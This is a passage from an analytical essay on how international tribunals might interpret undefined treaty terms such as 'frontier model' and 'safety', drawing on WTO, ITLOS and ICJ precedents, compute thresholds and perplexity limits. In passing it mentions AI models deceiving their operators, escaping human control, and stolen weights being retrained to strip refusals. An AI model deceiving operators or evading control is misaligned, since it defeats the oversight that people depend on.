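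One recent American definition would probably have almost no effect on how a treaty is read. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If a treaty banned the development of superintelligence without defining it, the United States could not plausibly claim that the ban covered ordinary AI such as spam filters, and no other party could hold it to that reading either. The context would show which sense the parties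 meant, and Article 32 would let a tribunal reject the absurd alternative.

### Three possible readings

Suppose governments sign a treaty in January 2027 requiring outside tests before any company releases a "frontier model". The treaty has no end date and does not define the term. In 2030 a dispute arises over a new model that its developer released untested.

On a **fixed-list reading**, the treaty covers only the models that led the field in January 2027. This is the narrowest form of contemporaneous interpretation, and it confuses a word's meaning with what the word applied to at the time. As Milanovic points out about "cruel", the meaning can stay the same while its applications change. The reading also defeats the treaty's purpose, because developers would soon replace every model on the list and the testing duty would not cover the replacements. It would make sense only if the parties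 had attached a list of models or had agreed to a treaty lasting a few months to deal with particular systems.

A **moving reading** covers the models that lead at the time of the dispute. It fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" best, since a frontier is an outer edge and people expect the edge of a technology to move. A tribunal would not need the presumption about generic terms in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, because the word's meaning has not changed. But a state breaches an obligation only if its conduct was unlawful when it happened, so the tribunal would need to compare a model with the best models at the time of its release, not at the time of the dispute.

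The moving reading makes it hard to decide which models are at the frontier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the best models counted, a treaty between the two countries might never apply to a Chinese model, and the United States would be very unlikely to have agreed to that. Developers also keep some of their strongest models private. A company could release a model that outperforms every public rival and still argue that the model was behind the frontier, because the company had a better one it hadn't released. A tribunal would therefore have good reason to read "frontier" as a leading group of models, and to decide which models belong to it by what other governments could observe.

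The **floor reading** covers any model at least as capable as the leading models of January 2027. It serves a safety treaty's purpose well, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2027 would still be dangerous after a better one appeared in 2028. Bletchley's "match or exceed" formula also supports this reading if "today's" refers to the date of signature. It is a less natural reading of the word "frontier" on its own, because few people would describe a cheap model with five-year-old abilities as being at the frontier. The obligations would also grow every year as more developers reached the 2027 level. Governments that accepted a duty for a handful of large companies could reasonably object that they had not agreed to regulate thousands.

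### What efficiency gains do to a fixed number

Negotiators can avoid some of this by setting a compute threshold. But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which Epoch AI describes as a gain in software efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.

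For an example with real limits, take the model treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Smaller runs would be free of both. If *m* is the halving time in months, then after *t* months a developer needs 10^24 ÷ 2^(t/m) operations to match a model that needed 10^24 at signature:

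| Time since signature | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^21 |
| 5 years | 5.1 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

At the central rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about 1/3 after one year, 1/23 after three years and less than 1/180 after five. After roughly four and a half years, a developer could match the capability of a model trained at the original limit with a run too small to need approval.

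The model treaty would also let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and the developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips would need five years for a run of 10^24 operations. An equivalent run five years later would take about ten days.

These figures extend an old trend, and the actual rate could be quite different. The estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out most of the later gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Recent data suggest faster progress, but they do not separate the effect of efficiency from that of spending. A treaty that restricted research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, could slow the decline.

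The same arithmetic affects the three readings differently. On the fixed-list reading, a new model could match a listed one with a fraction of the compute and remain outside the treaty, which would leave a large gap. On the floor reading, the new model would be covered, but a compute threshold meant to identify such models would have to fall from 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^21 within five years. On the moving reading, the threshold would probably have to rise, because companies keep spending more and training runs that once set records become ordinary. A fixed threshold would therefore cover too few models if the parties wanted a floor, and too many if they wanted to cover only the leading models.

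A tribunal is unlikely to raise or lower the compute threshold. A government would also struggle to withdraw from the treaty by arguing that the efficiency gains are a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows that argument only for changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a compute threshold now knows about these gains.

### Drafting around the word

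The model treaty of 2025 does not depend on the term "frontier". It targets artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues describe as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This description would be nearly useless on its own as a legal test. It gives no scale for "substantially", and because it says "all", a developer could avoid meeting it by finding one task that people still did better. By the time nobody could find such a task, the treaty would already have failed.

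The compute limits are meant to apply long before that, and they are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the threshold for the proposed ban. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They also expect efficiency gains to make models trained at the limit more capable, so the treaty would let the parties change the thresholds after it entered into force. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the drafters want changes to require the consent of only a few parties. This process would be quicker than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments but would give other members much less protection.

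The treaty text also presumes that unauthorised AI development has the forbidden aim of creating superintelligence, so other parties do not have to prove it. Governments rarely admit what a secret project is for, and the dispute over China's "designed primarily" wording for autonomous weapons showed how hard it is to test a purpose from outside. The presumption adds little to a ban on large training runs, which applies whatever their aim. It would matter more if another party's right to disrupt a project depended on showing that the project aimed at superintelligence. If the clause did not specify whether the presumption was conclusive, a tribunal would probably let the accused government try to rebut it, because a mistake would have severe consequences.

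In a paper presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke addressed how such limits should end. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommended a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. The organisation's conditions would then govern any relaxation. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

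Finke accepts that a compute limit does not stop progress, but he models relaxation only as raising the limit. If the parties wanted to hold capability constant before relaxation, they would first have to lower the limit. A fixed period would also weaken the case for letting an undefined "frontier" move indefinitely.

### Measuring the model's predictions

A limit on what pretraining achieves would avoid part of this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, roughly the uncertainty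 of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross each one only after a specified improvement in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

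One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it still applies if a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with less compute, because the score stays the same. Models might also reach the limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that its models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, OpenAI's models would pass through Pachocki's whole window in about seven weeks.

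But the measure doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining scores but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little on OpenAI's graph. A treaty that had defined "frontier" by perplexity in 2023 would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as near equals.

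Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica summarises two of the objections. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on how much progress in capabilities a cap would leave untouched. It studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that capability scores at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that the figure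 would transfer neatly to closed models under a real cap.

Treaty lawyers would also worry that "perplexity" has an exact mathematical formula but leaves open choices that change the result. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look closer to any fixed limit. A treaty could solve this by requiring an average per character instead and specifying the test data.

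Cheating is harder to define. Larsen, Lifland and Westover observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not agree on whether a new training objective or an odd way of dividing text was legitimate or an evasion. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that a reasonable third party could apply and improve. Pachocki did not name a third party. Without an adjudicator, a perplexity limit in a treaty would invite a factual dispute like the one between the United States and Russia over the range of the 9M729 missile.

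Only companies are discussing the proposal for now, so it would not help a tribunal interpret "frontier" in an existing treaty. It would help if governments used it as a basis for negotiating a treaty, as the WTO members in *Chicken Cuts* had used the Harmonized System.

### How a tribunal would probably read "frontier"

If a safety treaty had no end date and did not define "frontier", a tribunal would probably adopt a version of the moving reading. It would ask whether a model belonged to the leading group when its developer trained or released it, depending on which act the treaty regulated. Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention supports this reading because it gives terms their ordinary meaning, and "frontier" is ordinarily a relative word. In *EC–IT Products*, new kinds of screen could fit an existing description, which supports applying "frontier" to later models. Given the treaty's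 purpose, a model should also keep its frontier status when a better one appears, at least for continuing duties such as security and monitoring.

The tribunal would probably combine several criteria to decide which models were in the group, as the International Court of Justice did to identify the "main channel" in *Kasikili/Sedudu*. Test results would matter most, with training compute and the developers' own descriptions as supporting evidence. The tribunal would be unlikely to adopt a national law's threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the treaty's limit. Its decision would be fairly predictable for the strongest few models and much less so for one six months or a year behind.

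The floor reading would become more likely if the treaty copied Bletchley's "today's most advanced models", or if its preamble named dangerous abilities that the leading models already had at signature. A list of models or a short fixed duration for the treaty would favour the fixed-list reading. If all the parties had negotiated on the basis of one threshold, that threshold could count as context under Article 31(2)(a). A later agreement between them on how to identify frontier models would carry more weight than any of these inferences.

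## How would "safety" be read, in English and in other languages?

A tribunal can identify a frontier model by comparing it with other models. Safety is harder to judge, because it depends on which harms count and how much risk a government may accept. Trade tribunals have often decided what kind of risk justifies a restriction, mostly in disputes over food and plants.

### Risk in the WTO's food and health agreement

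The WTO's agreement on sanitary measures, which was also at issue in *EC–Biotech*, lets governments restrict imports to protect health. Each government chooses its own level of protection and may aim for zero risk, but Article 5.1 requires it to base the restriction on a risk assessment. For food, the assessment must evaluate the "potential" for harm from things such as additives and toxins. For pests and diseases, it must evaluate the "likelihood" that they will enter the country and spread, and the damage they would do.

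In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The panel that first heard the case thought that a risk assessment had to show a probability of harm. The Appellate Body disagreed, because "potential" refers only to what is possible, and it required no minimum size of risk. But science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone, and the Appellate Body held that this theoretical uncertainty was not a risk that Article 5.1 requires governments to assess.

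A government could consider risks that arise outside the laboratory, since the Appellate Body was concerned with risk in "the real world where people live and work and die". The EC could therefore consider the danger that farmers would give animals the wrong doses. This part of the ruling is useful for AI, where much of the danger comes from people who ignore a developer's rules.

The EC still lost, because its evidence did not address the danger it had cited. The EC had not assessed the risk of wrong doses, and several of its studies examined whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, not whether the residues in treated meat could. One of the panel's experts, George Lucier, estimated that such meat might cause breast cancer in about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body did not think his estimate outweighed the studies of residues in meat, which had found no danger, because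 he had not based it on research of that kind.

The ruling did allow governments to act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

In *Japan–Apples* (2003), most of the scientific evidence went against Japan's import rules. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, Japan accepted American apples only from orchards that were free of the disease, had a 500-metre buffer zone and passed three inspections a year. The panel found that mature apples without symptoms were very unlikely to spread the disease, and that Japan's rules were clearly disproportionate to the risk. The Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument that the panel should have deferred to Japan's more cautious view of the evidence.

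Japan's risk assessment also failed because it did not evaluate apples separately from the other ways fire blight might arrive, and it considered only the restrictions Japan already had. Japan argued in the alternative that its rules were provisional measures, which the agreement allows when scientific evidence is insufficient. The Appellate Body replied that evidence is insufficient when there is too little of it for an adequate risk assessment, which is different from uncertainty. Scientists had studied fire blight for many decades, so Japan could not rely on the doubts that remained.

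*US–Continued Suspension* (2008) explained how closely judges should examine the science. After losing in 1998, the EC commissioned new scientific opinions and in 2003 adopted a revised ban. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory duties, and a panel found the new assessment inadequate. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had tried to decide which scientists were right. A panel should ask only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support an assessment. The scientists may be in a minority, but their work must meet the standards of their field, and their conclusions must justify the restriction.

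This standard is hard to apply, since a judge can hardly decide whether reasoning is coherent without forming some view of the science. The Appellate Body could not decide from the record it had whether the revised ban was lawful. The EC and the United States settled in 2009 by agreeing to a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

If an AI treaty required governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment, these rulings suggest that a government would need evidence about the kind of system it wanted to restrict, but would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic warned of a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Although the researcher is a qualified source and the danger is life-threatening, the estimate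 is about AI in general, so it has the same weakness as Lucier's figure and would not justify restricting a particular model. Test results showing that the model had deceived its operators would be much better evidence.

The analogy is limited because the food agreement defines a risk assessment, while a treaty that only required "safety" would give a tribunal less guidance. However, in *EC–Asbestos* (2001) the Appellate Body extended part of its reasoning to the general trade exception for health measures, letting France rely on respected minority opinion. The food agreement also presumes that a measure is lawful if it conforms to certain international standards, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission. AI has no equivalent yet, and any candidate would probably have to pass the openness test in *US–Tuna II*.

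### Safety without a fixed level: nuclear power

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land, does not define "safety" or the acceptable level of risk. Its objectives include achieving "a high level of nuclear safety worldwide" and preventing accidents with radiological consequences, but its definitions clause defines only "nuclear installation", "regulatory body" and "licence". The preamble describes the treaty as a commitment to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards.

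Most of the duties concern how governments regulate. Each party must have an independent regulator and a licensing system, and must take "appropriate steps" to ensure that operators assess their plants throughout the plants' lives. When the treaty took effect for a country, the country had to review its existing plants and make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it could not upgrade a plant, it was supposed to plan to shut the plant down, but it could consider its energy needs in deciding when.

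The treaty relies on peer review instead of a court. At least every three years, governments submit reports on their own plants, answer written questions from the other parties and discuss the results at a meeting. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, it requires them only to consult within that meeting.

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to be upgraded towards the same goal. The parties could not agree on it, so in February 2015 they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles to guide them. The declaration could help an interpreter decide which steps are "appropriate", because all the parties present accepted it. But it would be hard to treat it as a binding standard, since the same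 conference had just failed to adopt one.

A government could run an unusually dangerous reactor for years without clearly breaching this treaty, as long as it had a regulator and filed its reports. An AI treaty written the same way would have the same weakness, and disputes under it would mostly concern whether a government had assessed a model and acted on the results. But it would be much easier to negotiate than a treaty that set an agreed level of risk, particularly while experts disagree about how to measure risk.

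### Which harms count as AI safety?

Nuclear negotiators at least agreed on the accident they wanted to prevent. Official texts on AI use "safety" for at least five different aims:

- **Preventing accidents.** The EU's AI Act treats a part of a product as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger people or property. This is the traditional engineering sense.
- **Preventing misuse.** When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
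- **Keeping control.** At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", ABC News reported.
- **Preventing harmful content.** A Chinese national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, requires providers to screen training data and answers for many kinds of content, including anything that violates "core socialist values".
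- **Protecting national security.** Before the same summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

These aims overlap. The code of practice that the European Commission published for general-purpose models in July 2025 has a chapter called "Safety and Security". Under this chapter, developers should assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chapter sets separate commitments on safety measures, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests, and on security measures, such as protecting the model from theft.

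The British renaming shows that a government can change what "safety" covers without changing most of the work. The institute still studies whether people could lose control of AI, but the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States went further in June 2025 and renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

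In a treaty dispute, these announcements would be weak evidence of the ordinary meaning of "safety", because they explain an agency's priorities and governments renamed their institutes partly for political reasons. They could still count against the government that made them. If Britain joined a treaty on AI safety, it would struggle to argue that the word excluded deliberate misuse, because its AI Safety Institute tested for misuse both before and after it was renamed. But Britain could reasonably argue that a change from "safety" to "security" in a treaty draft was substantive, because it had recently made the same change to the institute's name and given a reason for it.

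Of the possible meanings of "safety", the parties are least likely to agree on the one that includes harmful content. A Chinese official may regard unlawful political speech as a safety problem, while the American government has described controls on similar speech as censorship. A tribunal could not infer a common intention from a word that the two governments use so differently, so a party that wanted the treaty to cover content would need clearer wording.

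### Does "ensure safety" guarantee a result?

Suppose a treaty requires each party to "ensure the safety" of the frontier models that companies develop on its territory. This could mean that a government breaches the treaty whenever a model causes serious harm (a duty of result), or only if the government did not do enough to prevent the harm (a duty of diligence).

The best precedent is a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states that sponsor mining companies a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies follow the rules. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means" and make its best possible efforts, but does not have to succeed in every case. It reasoned that a company's violation does not by itself make the state responsible.

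Diligence can still be demanding, because the Chamber held that the standard may rise with new scientific or technological knowledge and should be stricter for riskier activities. In its 2024 climate opinion, the full tribunal called the diligence required of states on greenhouse gases "stringent". In its 2011 opinion, the Chamber also declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because companies might then move to countries with the weakest rules. AI developers could do the same by training their models in a country with few inspectors.

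"Ensure" sometimes requires a result rather than diligent effort. Article 5.1 of the food agreement requires governments to "ensure" that their own restrictions rest on a risk assessment, and the EC breached it even though it had tried to gather evidence. It is reasonable to hold a government to the result there because it fully controls its own regulations, whereas it has less control over a private laboratory. If the government itself trained a military model, a tribunal would have more reason to read the duty strictly.

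The words around "ensure" also matter. In an interim order in *LaGrand*, the International Court of Justice told the United States to take "all measures at its disposal to ensure" that Arizona did not carry out an execution before the final judgment. In 2001 the Court explained that the order had not required the United States to use powers it lacked. It still found a breach, based less on the execution than on the steps the federal government had failed to take. The government had done little more than send the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and one of its lawyers had told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding.

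### One word in several languages

*LaGrand* is also the leading case on treaties in several languages. The Court applied the rule in Article 33(4) of the Vienna Convention and chose the mandatory French wording over the softer English because it better fit the purpose of the Court's Statute. The Court did not think it needed the preparatory work, but it checked the record from 1920 and found nothing that ruled out this reading.

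The Court discussed only the English and French texts of its Statute, although the Statute is part of the UN Charter, whose Chinese, Russian and Spanish texts are equally authentic. A tribunal hearing a dispute with China over an AI treaty could hardly ignore the Chinese text.

The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* each cover both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between the two. China's main policy framework on AI risks, updated in September 2025, is called the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English, while English titles for the 2025 standard on generative AI usually call its rules "security requirements". Both Chinese titles use *anquan*. Both translations seem to appear in a single news story published after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*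 (2026) uses "safety" in its headline, but in the line below, Xi calls for action on "AI security risks".

Drafters can separate safety from security by adding or changing a word. Chinese nuclear texts use *he anquan* for safety and *he anbao* for security, and Russian ones add an adjective meaning "physical" when they mean security. Negotiators have been less consistent about AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Russian version translates "secure" with a word meaning "protected". The Chinese version uses *anquan* followed by *kekao*, which means "reliable", so a Chinese reader would find the idea of security in the first word, not the second.

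French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, whose meanings change from one field to another. In the nuclear field, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety is the *Convention sur la sûreté nucléaire*. *Sécurité* is the international term for protection against theft and sabotage, although French domestic law also uses *sécurité nucléaire* as a general term that includes *sûreté*. In aviation the meanings are reversed, with *sécurité* used for accidents and *sûreté* for attacks. If a French text required *la sûreté* of AI models, its meaning would depend on which field the negotiators had borrowed the word from.

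When a treaty uses a broad word in one language and a narrower one in another, interpreters can adopt the narrower meaning that fits both. The Permanent Court of International Justice did this in *Mavrommatis* (1924) with the English and French versions of the mandate for Palestine. In an AI treaty, the same approach could limit *anquan* to what English speakers call safety. But the International Law Commission declined in 1966 to turn *Mavrommatis* into a general rule, and in *LaGrand* the International Court of Justice adopted the stronger French meaning.

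*LaGrand* is the better guide because it applied the article that would govern an AI treaty. The English word "safety" can also cover some security matters, so a tribunal may find no real difference between the texts. That would change if the English text used "safety" in one article and "security" in another. Readers of the English text would then expect two separate duties, and the drafters of the Chinese text would need a second word to match.

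### Two accounts of the US–China dialogue

The outcome of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 shows how quickly two official texts can diverge. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together. They are nearly identical except in a few places:

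| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Creation | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, the two governments also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). None of Beijing's eight points mentions this. Two days later, China's foreign ministry still referred to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

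Neither text is a treaty. Each government issued its own summary, and the AI passages only promise talks and a channel. In *Aegean Sea* (1978), the International Court of Justice said that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and circumstances. Greece relied on an unsigned press communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued together, but the Court found that it did not commit Turkey to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The September texts are weaker evidence of a binding agreement because the governments did not issue a joint document. The American side was also openly reluctant. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

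If the two governments later put these words into a treaty with English and Chinese texts, the different names would probably matter little. The passages describe the same dialogue and channel, and the United States was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A tribunal applying Article 33 would conclude that both texts referred to AI. A later American administration might argue that "SI incidents" covered only the most advanced systems, but the Chinese text would be strong evidence against that reading.

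"Incident" would be harder to interpret. Neither passage defines it, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel. The American proposal on national security threats would exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, but the published words could include it. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent referred to "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His description comes from only one government, so it would not establish what both had meant.

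The two governments may not agree on what the dialogue is for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds that in earlier talks China treated AI mainly as one part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the first round of the new dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. An interpreter looking for a shared object and purpose would therefore find only the general one of exchanging views and avoiding misunderstandings.

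The word "safety" appears in neither AI passage. It came from the press, as in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An interpreter should not treat that headline as evidence that the governments agreed on anything called AI safety.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a further understanding on military AI, but his wording varied within one interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to human involvement in "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to the launch of a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a routine choice of supply route, but the other two would not. A lawyer would need an agreed text before drawing any conclusion from these remarks.

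### A model passes its tests, then thieves take its weights

Under the treaty described earlier, each party must "ensure the safety" of frontier models that companies develop on its territory. A company tests a new model for misuse. The model refuses to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the national regulator approves its release. Two months later, criminals break into the company's servers and copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They can now retrain the model to stop refusing and run it where nobody monitors its use.

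Whether the government has breached the treaty depends on both the meaning of "safety" and the type of duty:

| Meaning of "safety" | Duty of diligence | Duty of result |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | No breach | No breach unless the stolen copy causes an accident |
| Preventing misuse | Breach if the government did too little to have the weights protected | Breach once someone uses the copy to cause harm, and arguably at the theft |
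| Keeping AI under human control | No breach, because people took the weights | No breach unless the copy escapes human control |
| Preventing harmful content | Breach only if the government neglected a foreseeable route to such content | Breach once the copy produces such content |
| Protecting national security | Breach if protection was too weak for the likely thieves | Breach at the theft |

The successful tests would not be a complete defence under the misuse reading. *EC–Hormones* and *Japan–Apples* both required an assessment of the specific danger, but these tests measured a model running on the company's servers with its safeguards in place, not what a stolen copy could do. The danger was also foreseeable, because researchers had shown well before 2026 that further training can cheaply remove a model's refusals. A government that approved the release without asking how the company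 protected its weights would have a weak defence.

Under a duty of diligence, the theft alone would not prove a breach. The tribunal would ask what protection the government had required, whether it had checked that the company complied, and how valuable the model was to criminals or foreign intelligence services. The government would probably win if the company had met a demanding standard and the thieves had used an unknown software flaw, but would probably lose if its regulator had ignored warnings about the servers.

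Existing laws support both sides on whether theft of model weights is a "safety" matter. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", but only if it results in death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, and lists this separately from the duty to assess and reduce risks. A government defending itself could cite that separation to argue that protecting weights is a matter of security rather than safety. Its opponent could answer that the EU considered security a necessary part of a law meant to control dangerous models.

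The nuclear comparison supports the defending government's narrow reading, in which "safety" covers accidents but not theft. The Convention on Nuclear Safety deals with accidents at power plants, while a separate convention on physical protection covers the theft of nuclear material. But if an AI treaty had no companion agreement on theft, the narrow reading would leave an obvious danger unregulated. The Chinese text would also help the opponent, since *anquan* naturally includes protection from thieves.

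The outcome could depend on who stole the weights. If another party's intelligence service had stolen them, that party could hardly complain that the victim had failed to stop the theft. In the *Chorzów Factory* case in 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state cannot rely on another's failure to perform an obligation when its own illegal act prevented performance. Parties that had no part in the theft could still bring a claim if the treaty allowed it.

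### How a tribunal would probably read "safety"

If an AI treaty required governments to "ensure the safety" of privately developed models without defining "safety", a tribunal would very probably read this as a duty of diligence. This prediction is based on Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention and the 2011 seabed opinion. It would change if the treaty guaranteed a specified outcome, made governments liable for all damage, or regulated models that governments had built themselves.

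A tribunal would probably also read "safety" to include accidents, serious misuse and loss of human control, since official texts from several governments cover all three and a treaty on powerful models would have little purpose without them. The tribunal would be unlikely to include harmful content or national security in general, but a preamble that mentioned public order or state security would make those wider readings more plausible, particularly if the Chinese and Russian texts used *anquan* and *bezopasnost* throughout.

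Whether "safety" covers the theft of weights is harder to decide. If the treaty aimed to prevent catastrophic misuse and had no separate provision on security, a tribunal would probably require reasonable protection for weights, because Article 33(4) and *LaGrand* favour the reading that serves the treaty's purpose. A tribunal would be less likely to do so if the treaty had a separate article on security or a companion agreement like the one on nuclear material, or if the negotiating record showed that the parties had discussed protecting weights and left it to national law.

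The tribunal would probably follow *US–Continued Suspension* and judge whether a government's tests were adequate by examining the reasoning behind them, without repeating the science. A government that relied on a respected minority of experts could succeed if their work addressed the model in question. The tribunal would be less certain to take this approach if the treaty did not mention risk assessment. If the parties adopted a common test with a pass mark, the tribunal could instead check whether the model had passed.

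## Who would interpret an AI agreement, and can the result be predicted?

A tribunal's reading of "safety" matters in practice only if a tribunal can hear the dispute. The first treaty devoted to AI gives no court that power, but trade agreements that barely mention AI often let a panel issue binding rulings. Trade panels may therefore have to interpret a term like "algorithm" years before any judge interprets a term like "frontier".

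### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a framework convention on AI covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must ensure that activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, are consistent with all three.

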